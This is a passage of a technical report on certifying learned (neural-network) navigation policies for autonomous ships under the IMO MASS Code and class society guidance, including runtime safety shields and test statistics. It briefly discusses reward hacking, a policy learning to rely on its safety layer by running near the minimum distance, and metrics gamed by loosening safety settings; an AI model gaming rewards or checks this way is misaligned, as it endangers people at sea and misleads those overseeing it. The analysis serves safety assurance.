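The Code's definitions and its chapters on approval, risk, system design, software and navigation do not mention artificial intelligence, machine learning or neural networks, although IMO's announcement of the Code, *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), refers to "AI-enabled" ships. The Code defines an agent as a human or software that performs or supervises control actions, and one of its founding principles is that it should be technology neutral. It does not prohibit learned policies or set a special test for them, so they have to meet the same provisions as a hand-written planner.

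### The operational envelope

Under the Code, a ship has an operational envelope, which describes its capabilities and limitations. Each autonomous system on board has its own limits within that envelope, called its operational design domain.

The envelope must specify where the ship may operate, in what weather and traffic, with what communications coverage, and how people and software divide the work. A template in the Code gives the example of no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles. An applicant using the temporal-logic shield could set X to one, because the shield's proof covers only one other ship. This limit would be easy to check but would rule out most busy waters.

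Each system must also be able to detect whether it is still within its own domain. The ship may remain within its envelope even when one system leaves its domain. Suppose a learned policy is approved to handle one other ship, and a separately approved planner can handle up to four. When a second ship approaches, the policy leaves its domain and the planner takes over. The Code calls this a degraded state, and the ship can continue as long as the combined system remains within the envelope.

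This arrangement suits runtime assurance, but it makes the boundary of the policy's domain important. If the radar misses a second ship, the monitor will wrongly classify the policy as still within that domain.

### Fallback

A ship that cannot stay within its operational envelope must enter a fallback state that its designers defined in advance. They may define several such states for different failures. They must specify what triggers each state and how the ship enters and recovers from it, and they must be able to test these steps.

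The fallback must not create an intolerable risk to people, other ships, infrastructure or the sea. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback available at any time during normal operation. The ship must notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback. If conditions become too severe for the fallback, contingency plans apply.

These provisions do not make stopping the default fallback. Elsewhere, the Code describes a fallback state as continued operation at reduced performance, so a simpler planner that keeps the ship moving in a traffic lane could qualify. The applicant must still show that the chosen fallback is safe in each part of the voyage.

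### The master and the override

Every autonomous ship must have a human master, who is responsible for it at all times and has the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre if nobody is on board. If anyone is on board, even a small maintenance crew, the master must be on board too. Several masters may share a voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment.

The master must approve the voyage plan and any change to it before the navigation system uses it. If conditions require a deviation from the plan, the system must alert the master.

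The override must be simple to operate, let a person take control immediately and be independent of the system it overrides. A button that sends a request to the policy's own computer would not be independent, because a crash of that computer could disable both the policy and the button.

An operator can take control much more easily than they can understand the situation immediately. The Code also requires that operators have "ample time" and enough information to establish situational awareness, but it gives no figure for the time. The captains surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues thought they would need about three minutes in an emergency. An applicant therefore has to show either that the automatic fallback can keep the ship safe until the operator is ready or that the alarm comes early enough.

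The Code also expects operators to be able and prepared at all times to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome, which is hard after hours of watching an uneventful screen.

### Software and risk assessment

The Code's software principles call for an explicit operational design domain, testing throughout the software's life, and clear responsibility for its performance. All of the software's decision-making must be transparent and explainable, and its methods, data sources and design procedures must be auditable. The stated aim is for the relevant personnel to understand the technology and how to operate it. IMO sets no test for how much explanation is enough, so the applicant and the flag state have to decide what is enough for a neural network.

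The ship must also keep, for at least 30 days, records detailed enough to reconstruct its operations, including automated decisions. For a policy with a safety filter, useful records would include the command the policy proposed, the command the filter sent on, and the tracks of other ships that the policy and filter received. Without all three, an investigator might not be able to tell a bad decision from a bad measurement.

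The risk assessment must cover foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, as well as failures of single components. Most of the protection against these events should come from independent layers, and the number of layers should be proportional to the risk. A learned policy and a shield that rely on the same radar would be hard to present as independent layers of protection against hitting a ship that the radar misses.

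The Code refers to methods including IEC 61508, a standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). STPA covers unsafe control actions as well as broken parts, so analysts could use it to identify a turn that is safe in itself but comes too late, even if every component works as designed.

### Compliance with the collision regulations

An autonomous ship has no privileges over conventional ships and must comply with the COLREGs. Its navigation system must be able to avoid collisions and groundings under those rules. Decisions to change course or speed must be timely and within safe operating limits, and avoiding one danger must not create another that poses an intolerable risk.

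These provisions do not specify what the COLREGs leave open, such as how early to turn or which duty comes first when two conflict. The 20-degree turn and the time limits in Krasowski and Althoff's formulas would remain the applicant's interpretation of the rules until the flag state accepted them.

Because decisions must be timely, a filter that only prevents collisions would not be enough. The applicant would need a rule-aware shield, other evidence that the policy complies with the COLREGs, or a separate planner that applies them.

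### From concept to certificate

The Code's approval process has five steps, which can overlap:

1. The applicant writes a concept of operations, which describes the ship and how it will work, and submits preliminary designs and a high-level risk assessment. The applicant also drafts an approval basis, which sets out what the ship must satisfy.
2. A fuller risk assessment follows, along with a division of tasks between people and machines, a list of deviations from existing rules, and a plan for verification and validation.
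3. The applicant tests the systems and the ship according to that plan and reports the results.
4. For final approval, the applicant links the test results to the approval basis and explains why the ship is as safe as a conventional one. An initial survey precedes the certificate.
5. In operation, surveyors inspect the ship periodically, and significant changes require further checks.

The test plan must include incorrect and unexpected inputs, their order and timing, system faults, and the fallback states. Tests of a learned policy should therefore include late radar tracks and false targets as well as ordinary encounters.

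Simulation can provide some of the evidence, but it should not replace full-scale testing. Most experiments on learned ship policies have used only simulation, so they could support the early steps of approval but not complete it. The flag state can issue a provisional certificate before the full-scale tests, once the individual systems have passed their own tests and the flag state has accepted any simulation results. This certificate limits operation to a stated period and area. The full-scale tests also need extra protection, such as a different mode of operation from the final design.

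IMO records that delegates asked whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue provisional certificates. Under the adopted Code, the flag state's administration issues them.

Retraining a policy could mean repeating part of the approval. The Code calls for an additional survey after major modifications, which may include software updates that affect a system's compatibility, security or stability. The applicant must also re-evaluate the concept of operations after software changes and, if the concept changes, repeat the affected parts of the risk assessment. The Code does not state how much a network must change before its owner must repeat these steps, so the approval should specify this in advance.

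### From a voluntary to a mandatory code

The IMO plans to collect experience with the voluntary Code before making it binding. Shipping Australia, an industry body, describes this phase as closer to a stress test of the Code than a passive reporting exercise.

The committee's next session will discuss the framework for the phase. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) lists the session for 14 to 18 December 2026, so it had not met as of 5 December. Proposals before the committee include a standard feedback form from Japan and strict timelines from One Sea, an industry association.

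Work on the mandatory version of the Code is due to begin in 2028. The IMO expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. These dates could slip, since the road map includes an assessment of whether the Code is mature enough and allows the date of entry into force to change. Some delegates also argued that the quality of the rules should matter more than meeting the 2030 target.

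### DNV's guideline and class notations

The Code allows a flag state to accept a different approval process, which could include the methods of a classification society. DNV, a classification society based in Norway, summarised the Code for shipyards and owners in *IMO MSC 111* (2026). It had its own guideline for autonomous and remotely operated ships, CG-0264, years earlier.

The guideline's qualification process also starts with a concept of operations. The developer identifies the hazards, shows how the design controls them, and qualifies any new technology that existing rules do not adequately cover. Analysis and tests then have to show that the system performs as claimed. The guideline's minimum risk condition is similar to the Code's fallback state.

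In January 2025 DNV introduced class notations called AROS, for autonomous and remotely operated ships. They cover four functions: navigation, engineering, operations and safety. A ship can have a notation for one function without automating the others. The notation also distinguishes control on board from control ashore or a mixture of the two, and has four levels of autonomy:

| Level | Who chooses the manoeuvre | What a safety layer would have to do |
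|---|---|---|
| Remote control | A person away from the function being controlled | Possibly check the person's commands |
| Decision support | A person, with advice from software | Stop unsafe advice from reaching the person |
| Supervised autonomy | Software, while a person monitors it | Keep the ship safe until the person can take over |
| Full autonomy | Software, without continuous supervision | Keep the ship safe without relying on a rescue by a person |

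An autonomous ship must be at least as safe as a conventional one, a benchmark known as equivalent safety. The MASS Code uses essentially the same test. It is hard to show that a ship meets it by counting accidents, because serious collisions are rare. Suppose conventional ships of some type average one serious collision per 500 ship-years. An autonomous fleet would need about 1,500 ship-years without a serious collision to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher.

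The current stage of Japan's MEGURI 2040 project uses four vessels and two remote operations centres, according to IMO. Four vessels would take 375 years to accumulate 1,500 vessel-years of experience, so applicants have to argue for equivalence from risk analysis, simulation and tests of individual functions. The result depends heavily on whether they have identified the right hazards.

### Approvals so far

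Approvals already granted include one for HiNAS Control, a navigation system from the Korean company Avikus that can be installed on many ships and works under the supervision of officers on the bridge. Another is for a vessel in Ocean Infinity's Armada fleet, whose ships are designed for small crews and control from shore.

Neither approval is evidence that an approval body has accepted a learned navigation policy. Remote control may involve no automatic choice of manoeuvre, and a navigation product may use neural networks to recognise ships in camera images but choose its manoeuvres by fixed rules. The type of approval does not show how a system makes decisions, so it is not grounds for counting either system as learned.

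The MASS Code will not necessarily make it clearer whether a ship's navigation system is learned or rule-based. The record attached to each certificate lists the ship's autonomous functions, key systems, division of tasks, operating limits and fallback states. It has no entry for this distinction, although an applicant could include it in the description.

Most near-term applications will probably involve human supervision. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the American Bureau of Shipping, writes that attention is moving from fully unmanned ships to supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operation. For a learned policy, supervised operation would be easier to justify than unmanned operation, but only if the supervisor has enough time to act.

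## What does class guidance say about learned and opaque components?

The MASS Code has no special test for learned policies, so an applicant has to look elsewhere to find out what evidence an approval body might want about a neural network. Classification societies have begun to publish guidance on this. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (NI692, 2025) covers only machine learning and includes provisions for reinforcement learning. *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024), from the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), treats machine learning as one possible part of an autonomous system. DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (RP-0671, 2023) describes a general method for building a safety argument.

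### Status and scope of NI692

NI692 is a guidance note, and nearly all of its provisions use the word "should". It lists 18 sets of documents for an assessment, from a description of the system's intended use to a plan for maintaining it. The company that develops the system (perhaps a software firm) evaluates the model, and the company that operates it (perhaps a shipping line) validates the whole system under real conditions. The companies propose their own pass marks, but Bureau Veritas can reject them. It gives a maximum error rate of 0.3 as an example of a pass mark it might find insufficient.

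One of the note's main examples is an autonomous navigation system that avoids collisions under human supervision and may operate only when visibility exceeds two nautical miles. Most of the sample test results, however, come from a network that recognises objects in images. Every picture has a correct answer in that task, whereas several different turns are often acceptable when steering a ship.

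### Four operating states

Bureau Veritas asks the developer to define four states for the system:

| State | Meaning | Example for a navigation system |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The system works as intended within its operational design domain | All sensors work and the weather is stable |
| Degraded | A fault or the weather impairs the system, but it can continue without immediate risk | One sensor is offline, so the system switches to a simplified model and the ship slows down |
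| Fall-back | The system has left its operational envelope, and mitigation layers bring it to a minimum risk condition | A storm affects both radar and LiDAR, so a person takes over |
| Contingency | The system has left its envelope, and the mitigation layers have failed to ensure a minimum risk condition | The system shuts down and alerts the remote operations centre |

These are states of the learned system, so they do not fully describe what happens to the ship. Shutting down the software does not stop a ship moving at 8 metres per second. The fall-back example depends on a person, and at that speed the ship would travel almost 1.4 kilometres in the 2.9 minutes that captains estimated they need in an emergency.

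The examples also start with a visible fault or bad weather, but a learned policy can turn the wrong way in clear weather with every sensor working. The note's glossary calls a failure without errors or alerts a "silent failure" and suggests alert mechanisms and human supervision as remedies. A shield or safety filter would protect more directly, because it checks every command while the system still appears to be in its normal state.

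### Automation and human oversight

The developer must also choose a degree of automation and a degree of human oversight. There are five degrees of automation:

| Degree | What the learned system does |
|---|---|
| A0 | Takes no action, and a person controls all operations |
| A1 | Gives forecasts or recommendations to a person |
| A2 | Carries out decisions once the operator has approved them |
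| A3 | Acts without approval but always informs the operator |
| A4 | Acts without approval and informs the operator only in an emergency |

The degrees of oversight run from H1 to H4. At H1, a person initiates each action. At H2, the system initiates actions while a person watches and can intervene. At H3, nobody watches continuously, but a person can intervene in real time. At H4, people can intervene only after an incident. Bureau Veritas suggests using a matrix of the two scales to show which of the 20 combinations are compatible.

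A learned policy that steers while an officer watches would be A3 with H2. A2 would be hard to use for steering. Krasowski and Althoff's policies, for example, choose an action every ten seconds, so an officer would have to approve 360 actions an hour unless each approval covered a complete manoeuvre.

H4 also conflicts with another part of the note, which recommends that operators be able to halt, shut down or override the system at any time. This makes H4 unsuitable for a policy that controls the rudder. For systems trained by reinforcement learning, the note also calls for continuous supervision by a qualified expert. Read literally, that would rule out H3 too, and with it most plans for ships that sail without someone watching the navigation system.

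### Evidence about the model

The developer should evaluate the model on eight properties, including performance, security and complexity. For each one, the report should state the measure, the reason for choosing it, the pass mark and the result. Four of the properties relate directly to complaints about opaque networks. The last column below shows how a developer might test these four on a navigation policy.

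| Property | Meaning in NI692 | Possible test of a navigation policy |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Performance stays stable when the data or surroundings vary | Shift the other ship's reported position by 50 metres and see whether the policy still turns the same way |
| Reproducibility | The same conditions give consistent results | Replay an encounter many times and compare the commands |
| Explainability | People can understand the model's internal logic | Estimate how much each input contributed to a turn |
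| Confidence | The developer can estimate how certain the model is of an output | Check whether the estimate falls in encounters unlike those in training |

A policy that always takes its most probable action would easily pass the reproducibility test. Passing would not show whether a second training run produces a similar policy, and Bureau Veritas does not specify whether "the same conditions" include retraining. The note has no separate requirement that models be deterministic.

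The note suggests visualisation tools and SHAP for explainability. SHAP estimates how much each input contributed to an output. It might show, for example, that a policy turned to starboard mainly because of the distance to a ship ahead. That could help an investigator, but it would not predict what the policy will do in a different encounter. The note sets no minimum level of explainability. In one of its sample risk assessments, the model is expected to be "fully understandable by all operators", but SHAP would fall far short of that for a network with thousands of weights.

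Confidence scores also need care, because they don't measure whether an action is safe. In a sample operating log, every output must have a confidence of at least 80 per cent. A policy that gives each of two safe starboard turns a probability of 50 per cent would fail this test. Another policy could pass it with 95 per cent confidence in a turn that leads to a collision.

The sample pass marks also show how average scores can hide rare failures. In one robustness test, the model must reach an accuracy of 0.85 when someone deliberately alters its inputs. The sample report describes its average of 0.88 as strong robustness, although its lowest score is 0.83. For collision avoidance, the low scores matter most. The operating log allows an error rate of up to 0.08. If these errors were wrong steering decisions, a policy that acts every ten seconds could make about 29 an hour. These figures are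 only illustrations, but a developer who copied them into an application for a navigation policy would set the wrong standard.

### Validation and formal methods

After this evaluation, the ship's operator should validate the system in service conditions. The tests should cover all four operating states, expected and unexpected surroundings, and the override. In a sample report, the override must respond within one second, and the software must recover from a change of state within two seconds. Both limits are reasonable for a computer, but they don't include the minutes the ship needs to respond.

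Bureau Veritas allows developers to validate a system with one or more of the following: formal methods (mathematical proof of the system's properties), statistics, practical tests, simulation, and assessment against quality criteria. The proof for the temporal-logic shield is therefore a recognised type of evidence. The note does not describe how much testing such a proof could replace, or how to check that the ship model used in the proof matches the real ship.

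### Provisions for reinforcement learning

Some of the provisions apply only to what the note calls reinforcement-learning agents:

| Stage | What the developer or operator should provide |
|---|---|
| Design | The agent's goals, a justification of the reward function, and a description of its environment, actions and states |
| Training | A justification of the balance between trying new actions and using known ones, and criteria for gradually widening the area of exploration |
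| Protection | Circuit breakers, and safeguards against reward hacking |
| Operation | Limits on exploration and on new actions per episode, records of states, actions and rewards, and continuous expert supervision |

Justifying the reward function would mean explaining numbers that research papers often give without reasons. For instance, an assessor could ask why Krasowski and Althoff's penalty for a collision is no larger than their reward for reaching the goal.

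In reward hacking, a system puts collecting rewards ahead of its intended goal, according to Bureau Veritas' *Maritime Machine Learning Systems*, a web page about the guidelines. The guidelines warn that this could lead to unsafe or inefficient navigation, and suggest testing the reward function in varied scenarios. For a policy trained with a safety layer, the tests would have to include scenarios with the layer switched off, to show whether the policy has come to rely on it.

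Bureau Veritas does not define "circuit breaker". By analogy with the electrical device, it presumably means a mechanism that stops the policy when some limit is crossed, which would make it similar to the switch in runtime assurance. The note does not specify what should trip the breaker, whether the breaker must be independent of the policy, or what steers the ship afterwards. The last omission matters because a breaker that only disconnects the policy would leave the ship on its last course.

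The limits on exploration make the most sense for a policy that continues to learn at sea. The note describes decision-making models as designed to update themselves continuously from new data, whereas the ship policies described earlier learn in simulation and do not change in operation. For policies like these, the developer could apply the exploration provisions to training and replace the limits on new actions with a check for unfamiliar encounters. Krasowski and Althoff's policies always choose from the same short list of actions, so only the encounter in which a policy uses an action could be new.

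### Why safety layers fall into a gap

The note recommends protecting a learned system with fall-back plans that people carry out after a failure, fail-safes that automatically prevent further damage, and redundancies, which are backups of the system, its data or its model. The operator should also install automatic safeguards that respond when data are missing, scores fall below their limits or the system leaves its intended domain. For each trigger, the operator should define how the system detects it, what happens next and whom to notify.

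A runtime monitor with a fallback planner would fit these provisions fairly well. A shield or filter fits less well, because it acts before the learned system has failed. It might count as one of the "appropriate safety protocols" that the note also lists.

Bureau Veritas's NI692 excludes symbolic AI, which it defines as systems that reason with symbols and fixed logic, such as if-then rules. A shield built from COLREGs written in temporal logic meets this definition or comes very close to it. The note also excludes the integration of machine-learning systems into larger systems. An assessment under NI692 can therefore cover the learned policy, but not the shield or its connection to the policy.

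Most of the important questions about a shielded policy concern the connection between the policy and the shield. An assessor would need to know whether the policy can ever bypass the shield, what happens when the shield permits no action, and how often the shield has to intervene. They would also need tests of that exact policy and shield together. NI692 calls for "interoperability testing" with the broader system but gives no detail.

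The note also doesn't explain how to account for a safety layer when assessing the policy. A developer might argue that a weaker robustness score is acceptable because the shield blocks unsafe turns. The assessor could accept this, but the note has no criteria for how much weaker the score may be.

The note uses "hybrid models" to mean combinations of several machine-learning methods, and recommends applying the guidance to each method. ABS uses the same term for a model that combines physics with machine learning. Neither definition covers a learned policy inside a rule-based shield.

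A document on machine learning can reasonably exclude conventional software and integration, because separate rules can cover them. A developer can still build a case for a shielded policy, but has to assemble it from several documents and persuade the assessor that together they cover the whole system.

### ABS requirements for the whole function

ABS starts from a ship function, such as navigation, and treats the equipment and software behind it as a "system of systems". It requires tests of each part, the connections between parts and the complete function, and describes understanding behaviour that emerges only when the parts work together as crucial. The tests would therefore cover a policy and its shield in combination, although ABS has no specific provisions for shields. Unlike NI692, the ABS requirements are mandatory for ABS-classed ships with permanently installed autonomous functions.

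The requirements for a learned model depend on the function's risk level. ABS's own example puts navigation and collision avoidance in the highest of three categories for the consequences of failure. The risk level then depends on who supervises the function:

| Supervision of a navigation function | Risk level | Main requirements for a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone on board watches continuously | Low | Data checks, evaluation results and a record of the trained parameters |
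| Someone on board checks periodically or when alerted | Medium | The above, plus version records, performance alarms and defined triggers for retraining |
| Nobody on board supervises it, but a remote operator does | High | The above, plus a risk assessment of the model, simulations, trials and an operation envelope |

The low rating in the first row depends heavily on the person watching. The section on learned models requires no performance alarms at this level, although Murray and colleagues warn that people cannot stay alert through long periods of automatic operation. A company could therefore face fewer requirements by assigning an officer to watch the screen, even if that officer would struggle to react in time.

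The operation envelope is the closest ABS comes to describing a safety layer. The developer must define the conditions, the ranges of input data and the "reasonable decisions and actions" for which the model is suitable. In operation, a monitor compares the model with these limits and raises an alert when it departs from them. The ship must then respond, for example by taking a fail-safe action or transferring control to the operator. A shield's list of permitted actions could define which actions are reasonable. But although ABS requires a response to a departure, it does not specify that an unreasonable command must be stopped before it reaches the rudder.

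ABS reasonably justifies this envelope by pointing out that nobody can explore every condition in simulation and trials. That is hard to reconcile with its general software provisions, which require the test plan to identify all the situations that the function may encounter.

Some of the required evidence suits prediction models better than steering policies. The developer must report the differences between the model's predictions and the actual values, but a steering command has no single correct value to compare it with. The developer must also submit the final trained parameters, which for a neural network are its weights. These identify the approved version exactly, but a reviewer can learn almost nothing from them about how the ship will behave.

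A person must always be able to take back control, and every operator station must show which system is in command. Showing this would be particularly useful on a ship that switches between a learned policy and a fallback planner.

A policy that only advises the crew might fall under different rules. In June 2026, ABS introduced the SMART (CAA) notation, for crew assistance and augmentation (ABS, 2026). ABS's *Product Design Assessment (PDA) and Service Supplier (SS) Recognition* includes collision avoidance among the examples.

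### DNV's assurance modules

DNV's recommended practice applies to any system with an AI component, at sea or elsewhere. According to *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, a presentation by a DNV researcher (Hafver, 2025), the practice sets requirements for the assurance process. That process then produces requirements for the particular AI component, its use and the evidence about it. An applicant would therefore have to work out which requirements a ship's navigation policy must meet.

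The result is an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim such as "the system is safe" to evidence and assumptions. According to an extract from the practice in Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, the effects of an AI component can be understood only at the level of the whole system and depend partly on the component's authority, meaning its power relative to people and other components. The same network has much less authority when a shield can remove any of its actions than when its commands go straight to the rudder.

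The extract also warns against assuming that more human oversight always reduces risk, because an AI component may do some tasks better or faster than a person. In ABS's matrix, by contrast, closer supervision by a person on board never raises a function's risk level.

The practice lets each company assure its own parts. Hafver describes each part's argument as a module, with "assurance contracts" that keep the modules consistent. For a shielded policy, one module might show that the shield permits only verified manoeuvres, provided that the tracker's position errors stay below 50 metres. The tracker's supplier would then have to show in its own module that the errors stay below that limit. The policy's developer would have to show that the policy still gets the ship to its destination when the shield restricts it.

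This structure suits safety layers better than NI692 does because it makes the assumptions between components explicit, though those assumptions can still be false. If the tracker's errors reach 100 metres in heavy rain, the contract is broken and the shield's proof no longer applies.

### Retraining after approval

Retraining may be fairly common once a learned system is in service. In one of NI692's examples, radar noise causes a 30-second false collision warning. The crew switches to manual control, and the planned correction includes retraining the model on noisy data.

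Suppose a developer retrains an approved policy to handle fast ferries better. The shield and the operational design domain stay the same.

Bureau Veritas recommends that every update go through each stage of development again. The operator should then produce a maintenance report with new evaluation and validation results and a new risk assessment. But it recommends a new approval only when a change affects the operational context, which covers the system's purpose, limits and operating conditions. Under that wording, the retrained policy would need new tests but not a new approval, even though it might turn differently in many encounters. If the developer also extended the policy's domain from one other ship to two, it would need a new approval.

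ABS is stricter on this point. It counts revising a learned model as a change, and the owner must assess the consequences before making it. To keep the notation, the owner must submit modifications of approved systems for review and approval. If a change may alter the scope or objectives of the risk assessment, the owner must repeat the assessment.

In its announcement of the recommended practice, DNV (2023) called for continuous assurance, or at least assurance as often as the system changes. It contrasted this with conventional certificates, which normally last three to five years, and warned that each new data point could invalidate such a certificate for an AI system. That warning is true of a system that learns continuously, but overstated for a policy that does not change after approval. New data do not change that policy's weights, although they may show that traffic has changed since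 the policy was trained.

DNV (2026) later described continuous assurance as real-time monitoring, regular updates to the evidence and repeated assessment of the risks. In the ferry example, the developer would replace the evidence about the old network and check every claim that relied on it. The shield's module could stay, because its proof does not depend on the network's weights.

Neither the maintenance provisions in NI692 nor ABS's rules on managing change cover how an unchanged safety layer affects the work required after retraining. A developer who hopes to retrain often would benefit from settling this with the classification society before the first approval, including which tests to repeat and what results would require a full review.

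### The three societies compared

| | Bureau Veritas | ABS | DNV, from its public summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Guidance | Mandatory for the functions it covers | Recommended practice |
| Determinism | Asks for evidence of reproducibility but is silent on determinism | Requires predictable operation, with nothing on determinism for learned models | Aims for predictable behaviour under uncertainty |
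| Explainability | Asks for evidence, with no minimum level | No requirement for learned models | A relevant characteristic, judged within the whole system |
| Monitoring | Required in operation, but silent on whether the monitor must be independent | Performance monitoring at medium and high risk, with nothing specific on independence from the model | Continuous, with independence not mentioned |
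| Fallback | Fall-back plans, fail-safes and redundancies | Fail-safe action or transfer to the operator at high risk | Not mentioned |
| Retraining | New tests, and a new approval if the operational context changes | Assessment in advance, then review and approval | Evidence updated as the system changes |
| Learned component inside a larger system | Outside the scope | Tests of the parts, their connections and the complete function | Separate modules linked by contracts |

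DNV's summaries describe the principles of a 73-page document, so the full text may cover topics left blank in the last column. For Bureau Veritas and ABS, the table covers only the documents discussed here, not their other rules for ships and software.

Lloyd's Register, ClassNK, the Korean Register and the China Classification Society also have rules, which the table does not cover. A proposal from ISO (2026) for generating collision-avoidance test scenarios uses the definition of the operational design domain from the Chinese society's rules for autonomous ships.

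### The EU AI Act and marine equipment

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. High-risk systems need risk management, good data, documentation, transparency and human oversight. Bureau Veritas labels an example autonomous navigation system "high risk", but this is not a legal ruling on any product.

The Act affects ship equipment mostly through the Marine Equipment Directive, which sets the EU's approval rules for equipment on ships registered in its member states. The Act largely leaves equipment covered by the directive to the directive's own procedures, but it amends the directive so that the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it sets technical standards for AI safety components. Manufacturers would therefore meet these requirements mainly through future marine standards.

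Bureau Veritas concludes on its web page about the guidelines that the Act gives the maritime industry only limited clarity and leaves considerable gaps. DNV presents its recommended practice as a practical interpretation of the Act, but the practice does not include legal advice on compliance.

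## Does a verified safety layer remove the need to verify the neural network?

The class documents leave open how much evidence an assessor needs about a network once a safety layer checks its commands. A developer could argue that almost none is necessary, on four premises:

1. The safety layer is simple enough to verify.
2. It stops every unsafe command.
3. It works independently of the policy.
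4. Its assumptions hold in the waters where the ship may sail.

If all four premises were true, the network could not cause a collision, and an assessor would have no safety reason to examine it. The temporal-logic shield comes closest to this, because its proof covers any policy, even an untrained one. But each premise is only partly true for the ship systems built so far. A good safety layer reduces what the developer has to show about the network but does not eliminate it.

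### Is the layer simple enough to verify?

The predictive filter that Vaaler and colleagues built is far larger than a barrier condition, which can fit on one line. It plans 50 steps ahead and may have to keep the ship clear of 100 detected points at each step, which makes about 5,000 distance constraints, not counting any for other ships. Its solver uses a real-time scheme, which normally performs one iteration each time the filter runs instead of iterating until the solution converges. The command sent to the ship may therefore differ from the exact solution that predictive filter theory assumes.

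A developer can reply that checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A short program could recompute the ship's path from the planned commands, measure every distance and reject the plan if any is too small. Engineers would then have to verify only this checker and a fallback for rejected plans. They could treat the solver as untrusted, much as Sha treats the fast program in his sorting example.

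Given this reply, the premise largely holds for the software. But the checker takes its inputs from the tracker and the ship model, and only measurements on the water can show whether those are accurate enough.

### Does it stop every unsafe command?

Vaaler and colleagues softened their filter's constraints so that it could always return a command, and Krasowski and Althoff could not verify their emergency controller. Neither layer can therefore claim to stop every unsafe command. Engineers rarely hold protective systems to that standard, however. They ask how often the system may fail, and for a ship the calculation is:

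collision rate = (share of encounters with an unsafe proposal) × (share of unsafe proposals that the layer fails to correct)

If the failures are independent, the earlier figures of one dangerous choice in 100 encounters and one failed correction in 1,000 give one collision in 100,000 encounters.

Without evidence about the network, an assessor would have to assume that it proposes an unsafe action in every encounter. The assumed collision rate would then be one in 1,000, a hundred times higher. A safety layer can replace evidence about the network only if it meets the safety target by itself.

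### Does it work independently of the policy?

The safety layer's logic is independent of the neural network, but the two may still fail together because they often share sensors. In Vaaler and colleagues' system, the policy receives LiDAR data through a second neural network, trained beforehand to estimate collision risk, while the safety filter uses the measured distances directly. An error in that second network cannot affect the filter's input, but neither the policy nor the filter can react to a fixed obstacle, such as a rock, that the LiDAR misses.

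The policy also determines which situations the safety layer must handle. If the layer accepts any plan that keeps the minimum distance, the policy can earn its reward by running close to that minimum. At that distance, even a small error in the ship model can cause a collision. A more cautious policy with the same layer would rarely bring the ship that close, so a failure rate measured with one policy may not apply to another.

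The best answer is to test the layer with the worst commands engineers can devise, as Tearle and colleagues did with a deliberately bad driver. If the layer copes with these commands across the whole operational design domain, it should cope with a network's mistakes. It is hard to know whether the test commands were at least as bad as any the network will output, but engineers can check this by searching for commands that defeat the layer and repeating some tests with each new version of the policy.

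### Do its assumptions hold in the approved waters?

A flag state could approve the ship only for waters where the assumptions hold. Murray and colleagues proposed something similar in 2022, with automation that would work within a restricted envelope and hand over to a person when the traffic became complex or a model's uncertainty became too high. Approval would then depend on whether the system detects when it has reached its limits and whether the operator can take over, rather than on the model being accurate in every situation.

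This makes approval more realistic, but the developer then has to show that the model's uncertainty rises before it makes a serious mistake. Murray and colleagues distinguish between uncertainty caused by noisy data, which more data cannot remove, and uncertainty caused by too little training data. An unfamiliar encounter should raise the second kind. They recommend testing extensively whether models can identify their own limits, so their proposal still requires evidence about the network. They also consider AI better suited to detecting and classifying objects than to navigation.

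Some assumptions are hard to guarantee by restricting where the ship sails. A chart can show that a channel is wide enough, but not that the crew of an approaching ship will turn the right way. Recorded local traffic can help engineers set limits on how they assume other ships will move. If one encounter in 1,000 exceeds those limits, the proof does not cover that encounter, and the policy's behavior matters again.

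### Safety and performance need separate limits

An untrained network behind the temporal-logic shield would comply with every formalised rule but might never reach port. Even trained networks can perform badly, as Krasowski and Althoff's did when they ran with the shield after training without it.

Poor performance can also become a safety problem, because a ship that keeps stopping or turning back in a fairway obstructs other traffic. By the formula above, a policy that makes twice as many unsafe proposals also doubles the collision rate, unless the layer is perfect.

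An approval should therefore set limits for the policy and the layer together. For a small ferry, they might look like this:

| Measure | Illustrative limit | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings in which the layer makes a large correction | 5% | The policy relies on the layer |
| Crossings that need help from a person | 2% | The policy gets stuck |
| Average delay compared with a human crew | 10% | The policy or layer is too cautious |
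| Crossings in which the fallback takes over | 1% | The system often reaches its last line of defence |

The developer should finalize the layer's settings before measuring any of these. Otherwise, the developer could reduce the safety distance, which would lower the number of corrections and make a worse system look better.

*Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* describes a prototype test system and proposes scoring each simulated encounter for safety, COLREGs compliance and possibly efficiency. Keeping these scores separate would prevent a fast voyage from offsetting a near miss.

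### What test counts can establish

Checking performance limits takes fairly few tests, because the failures they allow are common. Collisions should be rare, so showing that they are rare enough takes far more tests.

In the three fjord settings, the ship with Vaaler and colleagues' filter collided three times in 300 episodes, or 1 per cent. The true rate for that mix of settings could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval).

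A test without collisions can only put an upper limit on the collision rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent encounters without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent at n ≈ 3/p, so 600 encounters without a collision support only a rate below about 0.5 per cent. Krasowski and Althoff's shielded policies completed 6,000 runs without a collision, but these runs tested ten networks on the same 600 constructed encounters, so they provide much less evidence about new encounters than 6,000 different ones would.

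| Collision rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Encounters needed with no collision | Encounters needed with one collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

A system must also be much safer than the limit to be likely to pass. If the true rate were one collision in 20,000 encounters, half the limit in the middle row, the ship would still have a 78 per cent chance of at least one collision in 30,000.

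Even one collision in 10,000 encounters is not very safe. A ferry with 20 encounters a day has 7,300 a year, so at that rate it would collide about once every 16 months.

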